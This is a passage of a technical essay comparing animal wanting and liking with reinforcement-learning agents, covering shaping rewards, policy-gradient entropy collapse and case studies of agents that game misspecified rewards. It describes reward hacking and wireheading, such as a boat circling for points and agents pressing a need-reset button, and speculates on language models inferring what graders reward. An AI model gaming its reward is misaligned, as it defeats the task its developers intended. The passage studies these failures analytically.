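That model explains how wanting can change at once, but Dayan asks why an animal would need liking at all. He proposes that liking is a first estimate of a food's long-run worth, which later evidence can override. His reasoning is that food matters for its nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to detect them, and by then the animal has done many other things. A sweet taste is immediate and usually a good guide to the food's worth.

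To make this precise, he borrows a technique from machine learning. Designers often speed up training by adding bonuses for intermediate steps, a practice known as shaping. Careless bonuses backfire. In one well-known case, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in small circles, because it earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a score φ (phi), its potential, and the agent's bonus for each step is the change in that score:

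δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

(With discounting, φ(next) is also multiplied by γ.) The gains and losses in φ cancel over any path that returns to its starting point. A boat that moved onto a tile and back would lose on the second move any bonus it gained on the first. This kind of shaping can therefore change how fast an agent learns, but not which policy is best.

In Dayan's account, φ rises when the animal tastes something sweet and falls when digestion is complete. Suppose the taste raises φ from 0 to 1 and the nutrients provide a reward of 1. The animal gets a positive error of 1 at the first bite, early enough to credit the actions that led to the food. When the nutrients register, the reward and the fall in φ cancel, so the animal learns nothing further. Dayan compares liking to a loan that digestion repays. An artificial sweetener raises φ but doesn't supply the nutrients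 that would repay the loan.

Dayan simulated three foods: one very sweet but without nutrients, one nutritious but not sweet, and one moderately both. The sweet food became attractive quickly and then lost all its value. The nutritious food gained value slowly but ended with the most. The moderate food rose quickly and kept its value. To his knowledge, no one had run this experiment on animals, so the curves are predictions. They have some indirect support. When researchers deliver nutrients straight to an animal's stomach, those nutrients largely determine what the animal comes to prefer. One study also found that sugar and a calorie-free sweetener released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, as one would expect if taste alone could produce a prediction error.

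One weakness of this account is that the taste signal would have to last until feedback arrives from the gut, and the animal would have to remember which food produced it. Rats that eat nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart have trouble learning which pellet was nutritious. Another weakness is that values in the simulation change only through repeated experience, so the proposal does not explain the salt lever without something like κ.

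A shaping signal gives the clearest idea of what liking could be in an artificial agent. It comes with the outcome, and changing it affects how fast the agent learns but not what the agent finally pursues. That is half of the separation between wanting and liking seen in rats. Few agents have such a signal unless their designers add one, usually to speed up training.

### Does the agent pursue reward at all?

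All of these comparisons assume that reward plays some part in what the agent is after. Alex Turner challenged this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, the update has roughly this form:

change in weights = α × advantage × ∇ ln π(action | state)

The last term is the direction in which to adjust the network's weights to make the chosen action more probable. The advantage determines the size of the adjustment and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. Reward is a multiplier in this update and never an input to the network. Turner concluded that reward shapes an agent's dispositions, and that there is no general reason to expect the agent to represent reward or aim at it. For instance, an agent that has never tampered with its reward signal has never been reinforced for tampering.

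Butlin reaches a related conclusion about feelings. A reward that arrives after a network has processed an input does not affect how the network processed it. If an experience had to occur during the processing, the network could not have been experiencing the reward as good. A language model in GRPO training, for example, finishes writing before its answer is scored. The boat-race models could not have been seeking points in any ordinary sense, because their prompts did not mention points.

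Turner's argument is persuasive for agents of this kind, but it weakens the analogy less than it might seem to. In the theory of incentive salience, a rat is drawn to a lever or to salt, and it need not represent its own dopamine. The corresponding claim about a trained agent is that it is drawn to the tile in something like the same way, and the argument leaves that open. Turner's argument does mean that the claim "the agent wants reward" needs separate evidence.

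The argument does not apply to all agents. Butlin's example is algorithm distillation, in which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learns from long records of another agent's observations, actions and rewards. Because reward is part of its input, the trained transformer can link a reward to the actions that preceded it and adjust its next action while its weights stay frozen. Agents that plan with a learned model of their environment go further if that model predicts reward, because they choose actions by comparing predicted rewards. In the Go program AlphaGo, a value network evaluates possible future positions, which makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to good ones, even after training has stopped.

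A language model could also infer what its graders reward from the task description or from material about training in its training data. If acting on that inference earned higher scores, training would strengthen the habit. This shows how an agent could come to pursue reward, but not that any particular model has. Testing whether one has requires examining its internal states and how it behaves when earning reward and doing the task call for different actions.

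### What is missing without a body

The standard agent has no hunger, salt balance or anything else that could serve as κ, so there is nothing for the salt experiment to manipulate.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, designers give the agent internal variables with ideal levels and reward it for moving towards those levels. If the ideal sodium level is 10, a mouthful of salt is a reward for an agent at 4 and a penalty for an agent at 10. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* uses a model of this type to reproduce animals' salt appetite. Dayan points out that the environment does not label anything as good for animals either, even food or water, so evolution had to build the evaluation into their bodies.

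A simulated need may be enough to explain an agent's behaviour, but philosophers disagree about whether it can give the agent interests. Some hold that only living things that maintain themselves have interests, so nothing can be good or bad for a machine. Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences of events that do nothing for their own survival, such as those connected with reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes involved.

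An experimenter can tell a language model in the prompt that an outcome has become valuable or worthless. If the model's choices change on the first attempt, stored action tendencies cannot fully explain the change. But a model that only reasoned from the prompt would change its choices too. In the salt experiment, rats were drawn to the lever itself, although touching it brought them no salt. A model would have to do something similarly useless before the result pointed to wanting.

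## Why does training on reward make an agent stop trying alternatives?

An agent trained on reward produces its own training data. It learns from the actions it samples, and what it learns changes which actions it samples next. This feedback often makes the agent repetitive, and repetition is evidence of wanting only if training would not have produced it anyway.

### Common actions learn faster

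The loop is easiest to see in a bandit problem, in which an agent faces the same choice over and over and each action has its own average reward. The agent keeps one adjustable number for each action, called a logit and written θ (theta). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

Suppose the agent samples action a and receives reward r. The policy-gradient rule raises the logit of a by α(1 − π(a))r, where α is the learning rate, and lowers the logit of every other action b by απ(b)r. Averaging over all the actions the agent might have sampled gives the expected update:

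expected change in θ(a) = α π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The factor π(a) is the action's probability. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, it learns about that action from 1% of its experience.

Training on reward can favour the wrong action for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, for an average reward of 0.149. With learning rate α, the logit of the best action initially rises by 0.0085α per step, while that of the second-best rises by 0.0376α, over four times as fast. The second-best action became dominant, and the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When the best action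 started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy converged quickly. The updates were exact expected updates, so the delay was not due to unlucky sampling.

### When entropy falls

The same update determines what happens to entropy. If each logit changes by a small amount Δθ(a), its probability changes by π(a) times the difference between Δθ(a) and the average change. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

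ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δθ(a))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. With the expected update in place of Δθ, this becomes −α Cov(ln π(a), π(a)[r(a) − r̄]). Entropy therefore falls when the actions that are already likely are also those with above-average reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used this result to explain entropy collapse in language models.

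An agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has a policy entropy of 0.80 nats. If only the most likely action earns a reward of 1, entropy falls at a rate of 0.099 per unit of learning rate. If only the least likely action earns that reward, entropy rises, but at a rate of only 0.032, because the update to a rare action is small. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives e⁻ᴴ as the threshold, where H is the current entropy. Raising a single action's logit increases entropy if the action's probability is below this threshold, about 45% in this example, and decreases entropy if it is above.

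Penalties have the opposite effects. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived the effects for four cases and saw effects in the same directions when they manipulated each group of tokens separately during training.

| | Better than average | Worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Likely action | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
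| Rare action | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy does not have to fall, since two of the four cases raise it. But a language model has usually learned enough from text to give good answers more probability than bad ones, and Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this alone makes the covariance positive. When a rare action succeeds, reinforcement makes it common, and rewarding it further then lowers entropy.

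How well the formula predicts real training depends on which version researchers test. Cui and colleagues report that covariance and entropy change matched exactly. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, correctly predicted the direction of the change in 95.5% of the intervals between saved checkpoints, excluding failed runs. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations when it used advantages to calculate the covariance. It attributes this to the theory's assumption of plain gradient steps, since real training uses a different optimizer. That objection applies to the step from advantages to logits, but not to the first formula, which holds for any small change in the logits, whatever its cause. In a real network the logits also share weights, so reinforcing one token changes the logits of others.

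Nor does a fall in entropy reveal what the agent has lost. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of a model's complete answers into three parts:

H(answers) = H(right or wrong) + p₊ H(right answers) + p₋ H(wrong answers)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Imagine a model that gives eight answers equally often, two of them right and reached by different methods. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. If training removes the six wrong answers, entropy falls to 0.69, which is convergence. If training instead leaves one right answer and one wrong one, entropy is again 0.69, but the model has lost a method and still fails half the time.

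### What sixteen samples miss

Real training replaces the exact average with a small sample, so an agent can miss a good option. If a language model uses some strategy with probability p, the chance that none of 16 sampled answers uses it is (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Probability of the strategy | Groups of 16 that miss it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

If the model uses a strategy in 0.1% of its attempts, it takes about 43 groups to have a 50% chance of using it once. Until then, nothing reinforces the strategy directly, so it can become more likely only if the model generalizes from something else.

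A strategy can become less likely even if it is never penalized. Suppose a model answers a question by a common correct method 55% of the time, by a rare correct method 5% of the time, and wrongly 40% of the time. In one group of 16 answers, it uses the common method ten times, is wrong six times, and never uses the rare method. GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. If each of the three options has its own logit, one update with a learning rate of 1, averaged over the group, raises the common method to 75% and lowers the wrong answers to 21%. The rare method falls from 5% to 4.2% because the update raises the common method's logit and leaves the rare method's unchanged, and the probabilities must sum to 1.

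The rare method can lose probability even when it is sampled. If it replaces one of the ten common answers, its logit rises, but the common method receives nine times as much reinforcement, so the rare method's probability still falls to 4.6%. Following the expected update in small steps until only 1% of answers are wrong leaves the rare method at about 1.2%, even though both methods received the same reward throughout. A real model may preserve the rare method better, because two correct methods can share steps, and reinforcing one then helps the other.

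### Slow escapes and permanent commitments

An agent that has settled on a worse action may be stuck for good or may only need more time. Theorists have proved results for both cases, mostly for bandit problems.

With exact expected updates, the agent always reaches the best action eventually, but it can take a long time. Mei and colleagues proved that after t updates its average reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the best possible, where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. If c is 1%, the bound is 10,000/t. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) cites a proof that with many states the wait can be exponential, even with exact gradients. (A "corner" is a policy that almost always takes one action.) The cause is again the factor π(a), which is close to zero for every alternative. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) extends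 the point to language models. Once a model nearly always produces one kind of outcome, such as a safe default, the gradient that could change its behavior shrinks with the probability of the other outcomes.

The natural policy gradient, a well-known variant, removes the handicap on rare actions. It divides each sampled reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so that on average each logit rises by αr(a) however rare the action is. This is exponentially faster with exact averages, but Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that it can fail permanently with samples.

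They consider an agent that keeps sampling the same action, and they call the rate at which the probability of all other actions shrinks the committal rate. Under the natural gradient, each repetition adds at least a fixed amount to the action's logit, so the probability of the alternatives shrinks exponentially. If the chance of trying something else starts at one half and halves at every step, the agent has a 29% chance of never trying anything else again. Under the plain gradient, the chance shrinks no faster than roughly 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going 999 steps without trying an alternative, and over unlimited time it is certain to try one.

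Mei and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can be sure of reaching it only if it converges no faster than 1/t. A faster algorithm has some chance of settling on a worse action. The proof assumes rewards without noise, so the agent can fail even when a single try of each action would reveal the best one. Researchers often interpret proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping rule, as a form of natural gradient. On that interpretation, some dependence on luck is unavoidable, which would fit the differences between training runs on the island task.

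Whether an agent commits to one action also depends on the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward to get the advantage. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave an agent two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The worthless action then has an advantage of +1, so taking it makes the agent more likely to take it again. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the agent settled on the worthless action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest. The researchers describe a vicious cycle in which bad updates produce a worse policy, whose samples lead to more bad updates.

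A high baseline, by contrast, makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has just done. In a second test, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that produced equally noisy updates. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline also led to the best action, though sometimes slowly. GRPO's group average estimates that reward, so GRPO should avoid the worst of the cycle. But a group with identical rewards still contributes nothing to the update, so it doesn't move the model away from a mediocre answer that it always gives.

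The plain sampled gradient has better guarantees. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that it keeps sampling every action and reaches the best one with certainty if the learning rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee of eventual success to any constant learning rate, then tested the method on four actions with ten runs per rate. At rates of 1 and 10, all the runs converged quickly. At 100, one run was still stuck after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. The theorem guarantees that these runs would eventually escape, but training may end before they do. It also assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it does not cover ties like the one between laps and loops in the boat race.

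### How clipping treats rare and common actions

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, they divide each token's new probability by its probability when the model produced the batch. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token that training is reinforcing, or falls below 1 − ε for one it is suppressing, that token stops contributing to the update. ε is usually 0.2.

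The limits are the same ratios for every token, so a rare token's probability can change by far fewer percentage points than a common one's. A token at 80% can rise to 96% before clipping stops it, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. If each batch takes a token just to its limit, getting from 0.1% to 50% requires 35 batches, and the model must sample the token in every one of them. Xu and colleagues found a matching pattern in training, where the updates that the upper limit cut off would mostly have raised entropy and those that the lower limit cut off would mostly have reduced it. Some later algorithms therefore raise only the upper limit.

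Clipping also slows collapse. Petrenko and colleagues proved that if every token's ratio stays within the limits, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch when ε is 0.2. Ten batches at that limit would still leave only 11% of the original entropy. Clipping is not the root cause of the collapse, since Xu and colleagues saw much the same fall when they made only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect.

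Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to rounding in common training software, which stores the logarithms of token probabilities in a 16-bit format called BF16. The rounding errors are as often positive as negative, but converting logarithms back into ratios makes the positive errors count for more. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1, for example, produce ratios that average 1.005 instead of 1. Reinforced tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and suppressed tokens reach the lower limit too late, which favours a fall in entropy. Rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when the researchers corrected the rounding errors and also trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in one set of runs rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

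### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy preserves

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training began. The aim is then to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] over the actions that the current policy takes.

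At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(a) − β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] to be the same for every action, and solving for π gives

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Comparing two actions removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

If two actions earn the same reward, the optimum under the penalty keeps them in their original proportions. In the example with two correct methods, a small β would remove the wrong answers and leave the common method at 92% and the rare one at 8%. Without the penalty, the rare method fell to about 1.2%.

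Small differences in reward undo this protection. Suppose a model writes in ten styles equally often, and a grader scores one style 0.1 higher than the rest. The optimal share of that style depends on β:

| β | Optimal share of the favoured style |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

A policy at this optimum has converged correctly on the objective it was given. If the grader's slight preference is a mistake, the reward is misspecified, and better exploration would not help. The optimum can also be narrow when all correct answers score the same, because it keeps the reference policy's proportions among them. For example, a method that produced 1% of the reference policy's correct answers still produces 1% of them at the optimum.

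In practice, training may never reach this optimum. The penalty is averaged over what the policy currently does, so it increases little when the policy stops doing something. Abandoning a strategy that the reference policy used 5% of the time adds only 0.051β to the penalty. The penalty's pull back towards the strategy is also multiplied by the strategy's current probability, as the reward's pull is.

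### When early experience weighs too heavily

Agents that learn action values, such as DQN, can keep exploring however confident they become. Many take a random action a fixed share of the time. If an agent has four actions and chooses randomly 10% of the time, each action that looks inferior still has a 2.5% chance of being taken at every step. That is enough to test single actions but not long plans, because the chance of taking ten particular inferior-looking actions in a row is about one in ten quadrillion.

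These agents can also fail to learn from good experience they already have. Most store past steps and train on random samples of them. If an agent samples one stored step at each moment and never discards any, then by time T it has trained on the step from time i about ln(T/i) times. It therefore trains most on its earliest, clumsiest behaviour. After a million steps, it has trained on step 1,000 about 6.9 times and on step 500,000 only about 0.7 times.

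In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues called an agent's overreliance on early experience "primacy bias". In one experiment, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training, but the agent did not recover. In another experiment, they trained a freshly initialized agent on the data that a struggling agent had collected, and the new agent learned well. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, but the struggling agent's network could no longer learn from it.

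Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. One cause is units that output zero for every input, because no gradient passes through them and they stop changing. It can also happen in training without reward. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network trained on a long series of image-classification tasks fell from 89% accuracy on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. An agent whose network has lost plasticity could sample a better action repeatedly and still not adopt it.

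### Where wanting could enter

The agent in Chung and colleagues' two-action test consists of a single adjustable number. It has no cues, predictions of outcomes or internal needs, yet in some runs it chose a reward of 0 over a reward of 1 until the experiment ended. Those runs meet both the preference test and the sampling test, so sampling and reinforcement are enough to produce a learner failure.

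They can also make an agent keep choosing an option after it loses its value. Suppose a model trained with GRPO chooses one option 99.9% of the time, and that option suddenly becomes worthless. In 98% of groups, all 16 answers would choose it and score zero, so those groups would not change the model. The model would keep choosing the worthless option through a long stretch of training, much as a compulsive agent would, but simply because it had nothing to compare the option with.

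Making the agent try the better alternative often enough would help to separate the explanations. An agent that lacked only experience with that alternative should switch to it. The simulated agent in Redish's model of addiction would still go back to the drug. An agent with primacy bias might also fail to switch, but a fresh network trained on the same experience should choose the better option.

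## Do simple agents get stuck on states linked to reward?

The preference test is often easy to apply in a small simulated world, because researchers can calculate how much reward the best policy would earn and compare it with what a trained agent earns. Some of the best-known cases of agents circling do not meet the test, because circling earned them more reward than finishing the task would have.

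### Loops that pay

OpenAI reported that the boat in CoastRunners scored more by circling in a lagoon than it could have by completing the course. OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games that would teach it what racing games usually reward. These remedies fit the diagnosis of a misspecified reward, because each would give the agent a better objective rather than make it explore more.

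DeepMind classes the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward. An older case also involved one. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm had an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. The agent learned to ride in circles to collect its shaping reward.

The agent can earn more bonus points by circling than by riding straight to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bonus is 1 point for every metre gained. Riding straight there earns 1,000 bonus points. A circle 10 metres across earns 10 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half. After 100 laps the circling bicycle has matched the direct route, and it can keep earning until the episode ends. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*,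 traced such "bugs" to bonuses that, unlike changes in a potential, do not cancel over a lap.

An agent like this could still meet the devaluation or cost test, if it kept circling after the points stopped or became expensive.

### A television with a channel button

Some agents earn reward for finding things they cannot predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents a second network that predicts what the agent will see next. The curiosity reward is the squared difference between that prediction and what the agent actually sees. As the network learns to predict a place, the reward there fades and the agent has reason to move on. In about 75% of 48 Atari games, agents trained on curiosity alone scored higher than agents acting at random. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returns them to the start of the game,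 which is familiar and so earns little curiosity reward.

The method fails when outcomes are random, because the reward for seeing them never fades. Suppose a television switches to one of 30 equally likely channels at each press of a button, and the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the channel that appeared. Once the network has learned the true probabilities, the agent still earns ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, for every press. In a room it knows well, the agent earns close to zero.

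Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal and earning 1 point for reaching it. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal. With the curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel, expecting the agents to get stuck watching it. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still came to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

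One of the two versions they tested represents only those features of a scene that help to identify the agent's last action, so it should ignore noise that the agent doesn't affect. Here, though, the agent's own action changes the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a fall in the error instead of the error itself. Counting how often the agent has visited each state also avoids the problem in small grid worlds, but it is impractical where almost every state is new. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch at any time. Both a standard curiosity method and an improved version produced their highest rewards at the television, although the improved version was less distracted.

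The agent's attraction to the television resembles rats' stronger attraction to unreliable food cues. But uncertainty doesn't get the rats more food, whereas a curiosity reward directly rewards unpredictability, so watching television is mainly a sign of a misspecified reward. A devaluation test would fix the television on one channel. If the agent's predictor was still learning, the agent should lose interest as the picture became familiar. It would be much harder to explain why an agent kept pressing the button.

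### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan and colleagues tried to produce addiction in a version of Snake. A four-cell snake moves around an 8-by-8 board and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Eating a seed earns 20 points and adds one cell to its length. A "drug" fruit earns k times as many points but adds u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder. They started from Redish's model of addiction but left out its lower limit on the prediction error. Their drug is therefore only a larger reward with a delayed drawback, and ordinary learning could in principle estimate its value correctly.

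They derived two conditions for addiction. Let V be the value of the state the snake reaches by eating the seed, and let the drug lead to a state worth V/l, where l is greater than 1. The agent will choose the drug if

20k + γV/l > 20 + γV

which rearranges to

20(k − 1) / [γ(1 − 1/l)] > V

V cannot exceed 20(n² − L₀), the points for filling the whole board with seeds, where n is the width of the board and L₀ the snake's starting length. Since 1 − 1/l is less than 1, leaving it out only makes the condition stricter. The drug is therefore certain to win if

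(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The second condition, k/u < 1, means that the drug earns less than a seed for each cell it adds, so a snake that filled the board with drugs would score less than one that filled it with seeds.

With γ at 0.9, the paper's three settings give these results:

| Setting | k | u | (k − 1)/γ, which must exceed 60 | k/u, which must be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward from the drug | 0 | 0 | – | – |
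| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

The paper states that the strong drug satisfies both conditions, but the drug misses the first by a factor of more than ten. To satisfy the first condition, k would have to exceed 55. The second condition would then require a drug that adds at least 56 cells, so a single bite would leave the snake filling at least 60 of the board's 64 cells.

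Addiction is still possible when the condition is not met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also much stricter than it needs to be, since it adds up every possible seed without discounting. With γ at 0.9, even eating a seed at every step would give the snake's state a value of only 10 seeds. The strong drug falls short of this lower threshold too, so the derivation gives no reason to expect addiction in any of the three settings.

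Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and tested each setting 100 times. Agents in the setting without a rewarding drug scored clearly higher, both in training and in the tests. Agents with the strong drug did better than agents with the weak one. Both groups of drug-trained agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

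The lower scores are some evidence for the preference test. An agent that steered around the drugs would have played nearly the same game as the agents that had no reason to eat them, and could have scored about as well. A perfect player should clearly avoid the strong drug, because filling the 60 free cells with seeds earns 1,200 points and filling them with drugs earns about 900. An agent that usually crashes early has less reason to avoid it, because one drug now is worth six seeds it may never reach.

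The eating pattern is weak evidence of compulsion, because a snake that headed for whichever fruit was nearer would also eat the two in roughly equal numbers. The comparison also lacks a fruit that adds length without earning points, so the longer body alone could explain the lower scores. Nobody changed the drug's reward or cost after training, so the devaluation and cost tests have not been done. The researchers suggest that their agents had settled on a mediocre policy that better exploration would have improved, which would make this an ordinary learner failure.

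### A reward with a ceiling

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a much clearer learner failure in agents with simulated needs. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Success at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640. The agent also has needs to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step, up to 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need for new views by 0.1, while picking up an object or moving a door sets the matching need to zero. The agent's network receives the current needs as part of its input.

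Squaring the needs and adding them gives the drive, D, and the agent earns reward for reducing it:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. If the agent picks up the key immediately, one need falls from 0.5 to zero, so the agent gets a reward of 0.25, minus a little because the other two needs grow.

In some runs, Metoyer also let the agent set all three needs to zero with a seventh action, which does nothing in the other runs. Taking this action is wireheading, since the needs are inputs to the reward.

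However often the agent presses, it cannot earn more than 0.75 this way. Adding up the rewards over an episode of T steps makes every intermediate drive cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D at step T−1 − D at step T) = D₀ − D at step T

The drive is never negative, so the total is at most D₀. Suppose the agent presses the button and then waits ten steps, with g at 1/160. Each need grows to 0.0625 and the drive to about 0.012. The agent loses 0.012 in reward while this happens, and the next press only pays that back. With discounting, the total over a long episode becomes approximately

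D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

which is also at most 0.75. The reward is close to the harmless kind of shaping that Ng and colleagues described, with −D as the potential. It differs in that the drive left at the end of the episode does not cancel, and the reward does not discount the drive.

An episode without success can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total, which is less than solving the task earns. Metoyer took 200 layouts of DoorKey, found the shortest solution to each (a median of 17 steps), and replayed it with the needs included. At the growth rates used in the button experiments, an agent that pressed the button once or twice on its way to the goal would earn at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy wireheads a little and still completes the task. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume full knowledge of the layout. The trained agents saw only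 a window of 7 by 7 cells, though this was enough for most agents without the button to learn the task.

### Two successes in eighty runs

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run, at two growth rates. Half the runs used normalization, which rescales the advantages in each small batch to a standard spread. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

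| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without the button, 71 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 2 of 80 with it. Agents with the button still picked up the key in 73–92% of episodes, but they opened the door in only 14–17%, and their average episode ran nearly to the time limit.

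The trained agents pressed the button more often than chance only at the faster growth rate. An agent choosing among seven actions at random would press on about 91 of 640 steps, or 14%. At the faster rate, the trained agents pressed on 27% of steps with normalization and 19% without it. At the slower rate, they pressed on 6% and 10%. All 80 runs averaged more than five presses per episode, but five is far below chance, so this average doesn't show that the agents pressed compulsively, as Olds's rats did.

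The policies of agents with the button generally stayed close to random. The highest possible entropy for seven actions is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and the four groups with the button ended with medians between 1.84 and 1.94. The groups without it ended between 0.07 and 1.14. Monitoring for entropy collapse would have flagged the wrong agents, since the group with the lowest median solved the task in all 20 runs.

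When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the same 200 layouts, they earned 0.69 to 0.72 in total, less than half of what the best solutions earn. They scored far worse than an available alternative on their own training reward, as the preference test requires. But they do not meet the sampling test, because they kept trying everything. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. The agents' internal state did narrow, with their drive averaging only 0.02 to 0.04 over an episode. This is a learner failure, and the agents showed almost none of the fixation that "compulsion" suggests.

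It also lacks the history of an addiction, in which a drug displaces things a person used to do. Metoyer predicted that at least a fifth of the runs that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. The rest reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

### Why a nearly random agent stops improving

Metoyer's explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already collects most of the capped reward, while frequent small rewards for relief drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

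The discounted formula supports the first part. An agent that chose actions at random would reset its needs every seven steps on average. At the slower growth rate, it would earn at least 0.69 from its needs, even if only the button relieved them. After two million steps of training, the trained agents earned 0.69 and 0.71 from theirs, so training had added almost nothing. At the faster rate, random play would earn at least 0.55, and the trained agents earned 0.70 to 0.72. They had learned to press the button more often, at roughly the right rate, but had learned little else.

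The button also removes the guidance that the reward otherwise provides. Without the button, an agent can earn about 0.25 for picking up the key and about as much for opening the door, and these rewards guide it toward the goal. If the agent pressed the button six steps ago, at the slower growth rate, picking up the key relieves a need of only 0.0375 and earns 0.0014. Another of Metoyer's results suggests that the reward was useful because the agent earned it for these two steps. Agents whose needs never grew back learned DoorKey about as fast as agents whose needs did, so the regrowth brought no benefit.

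Lost guidance could explain all the failures in runs without normalization, because agents trained that way on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey either. It cannot explain the failures with normalization, where agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs, and the button that let agents satisfy them without doing the task, cut that to 1 at the slower growth rate.

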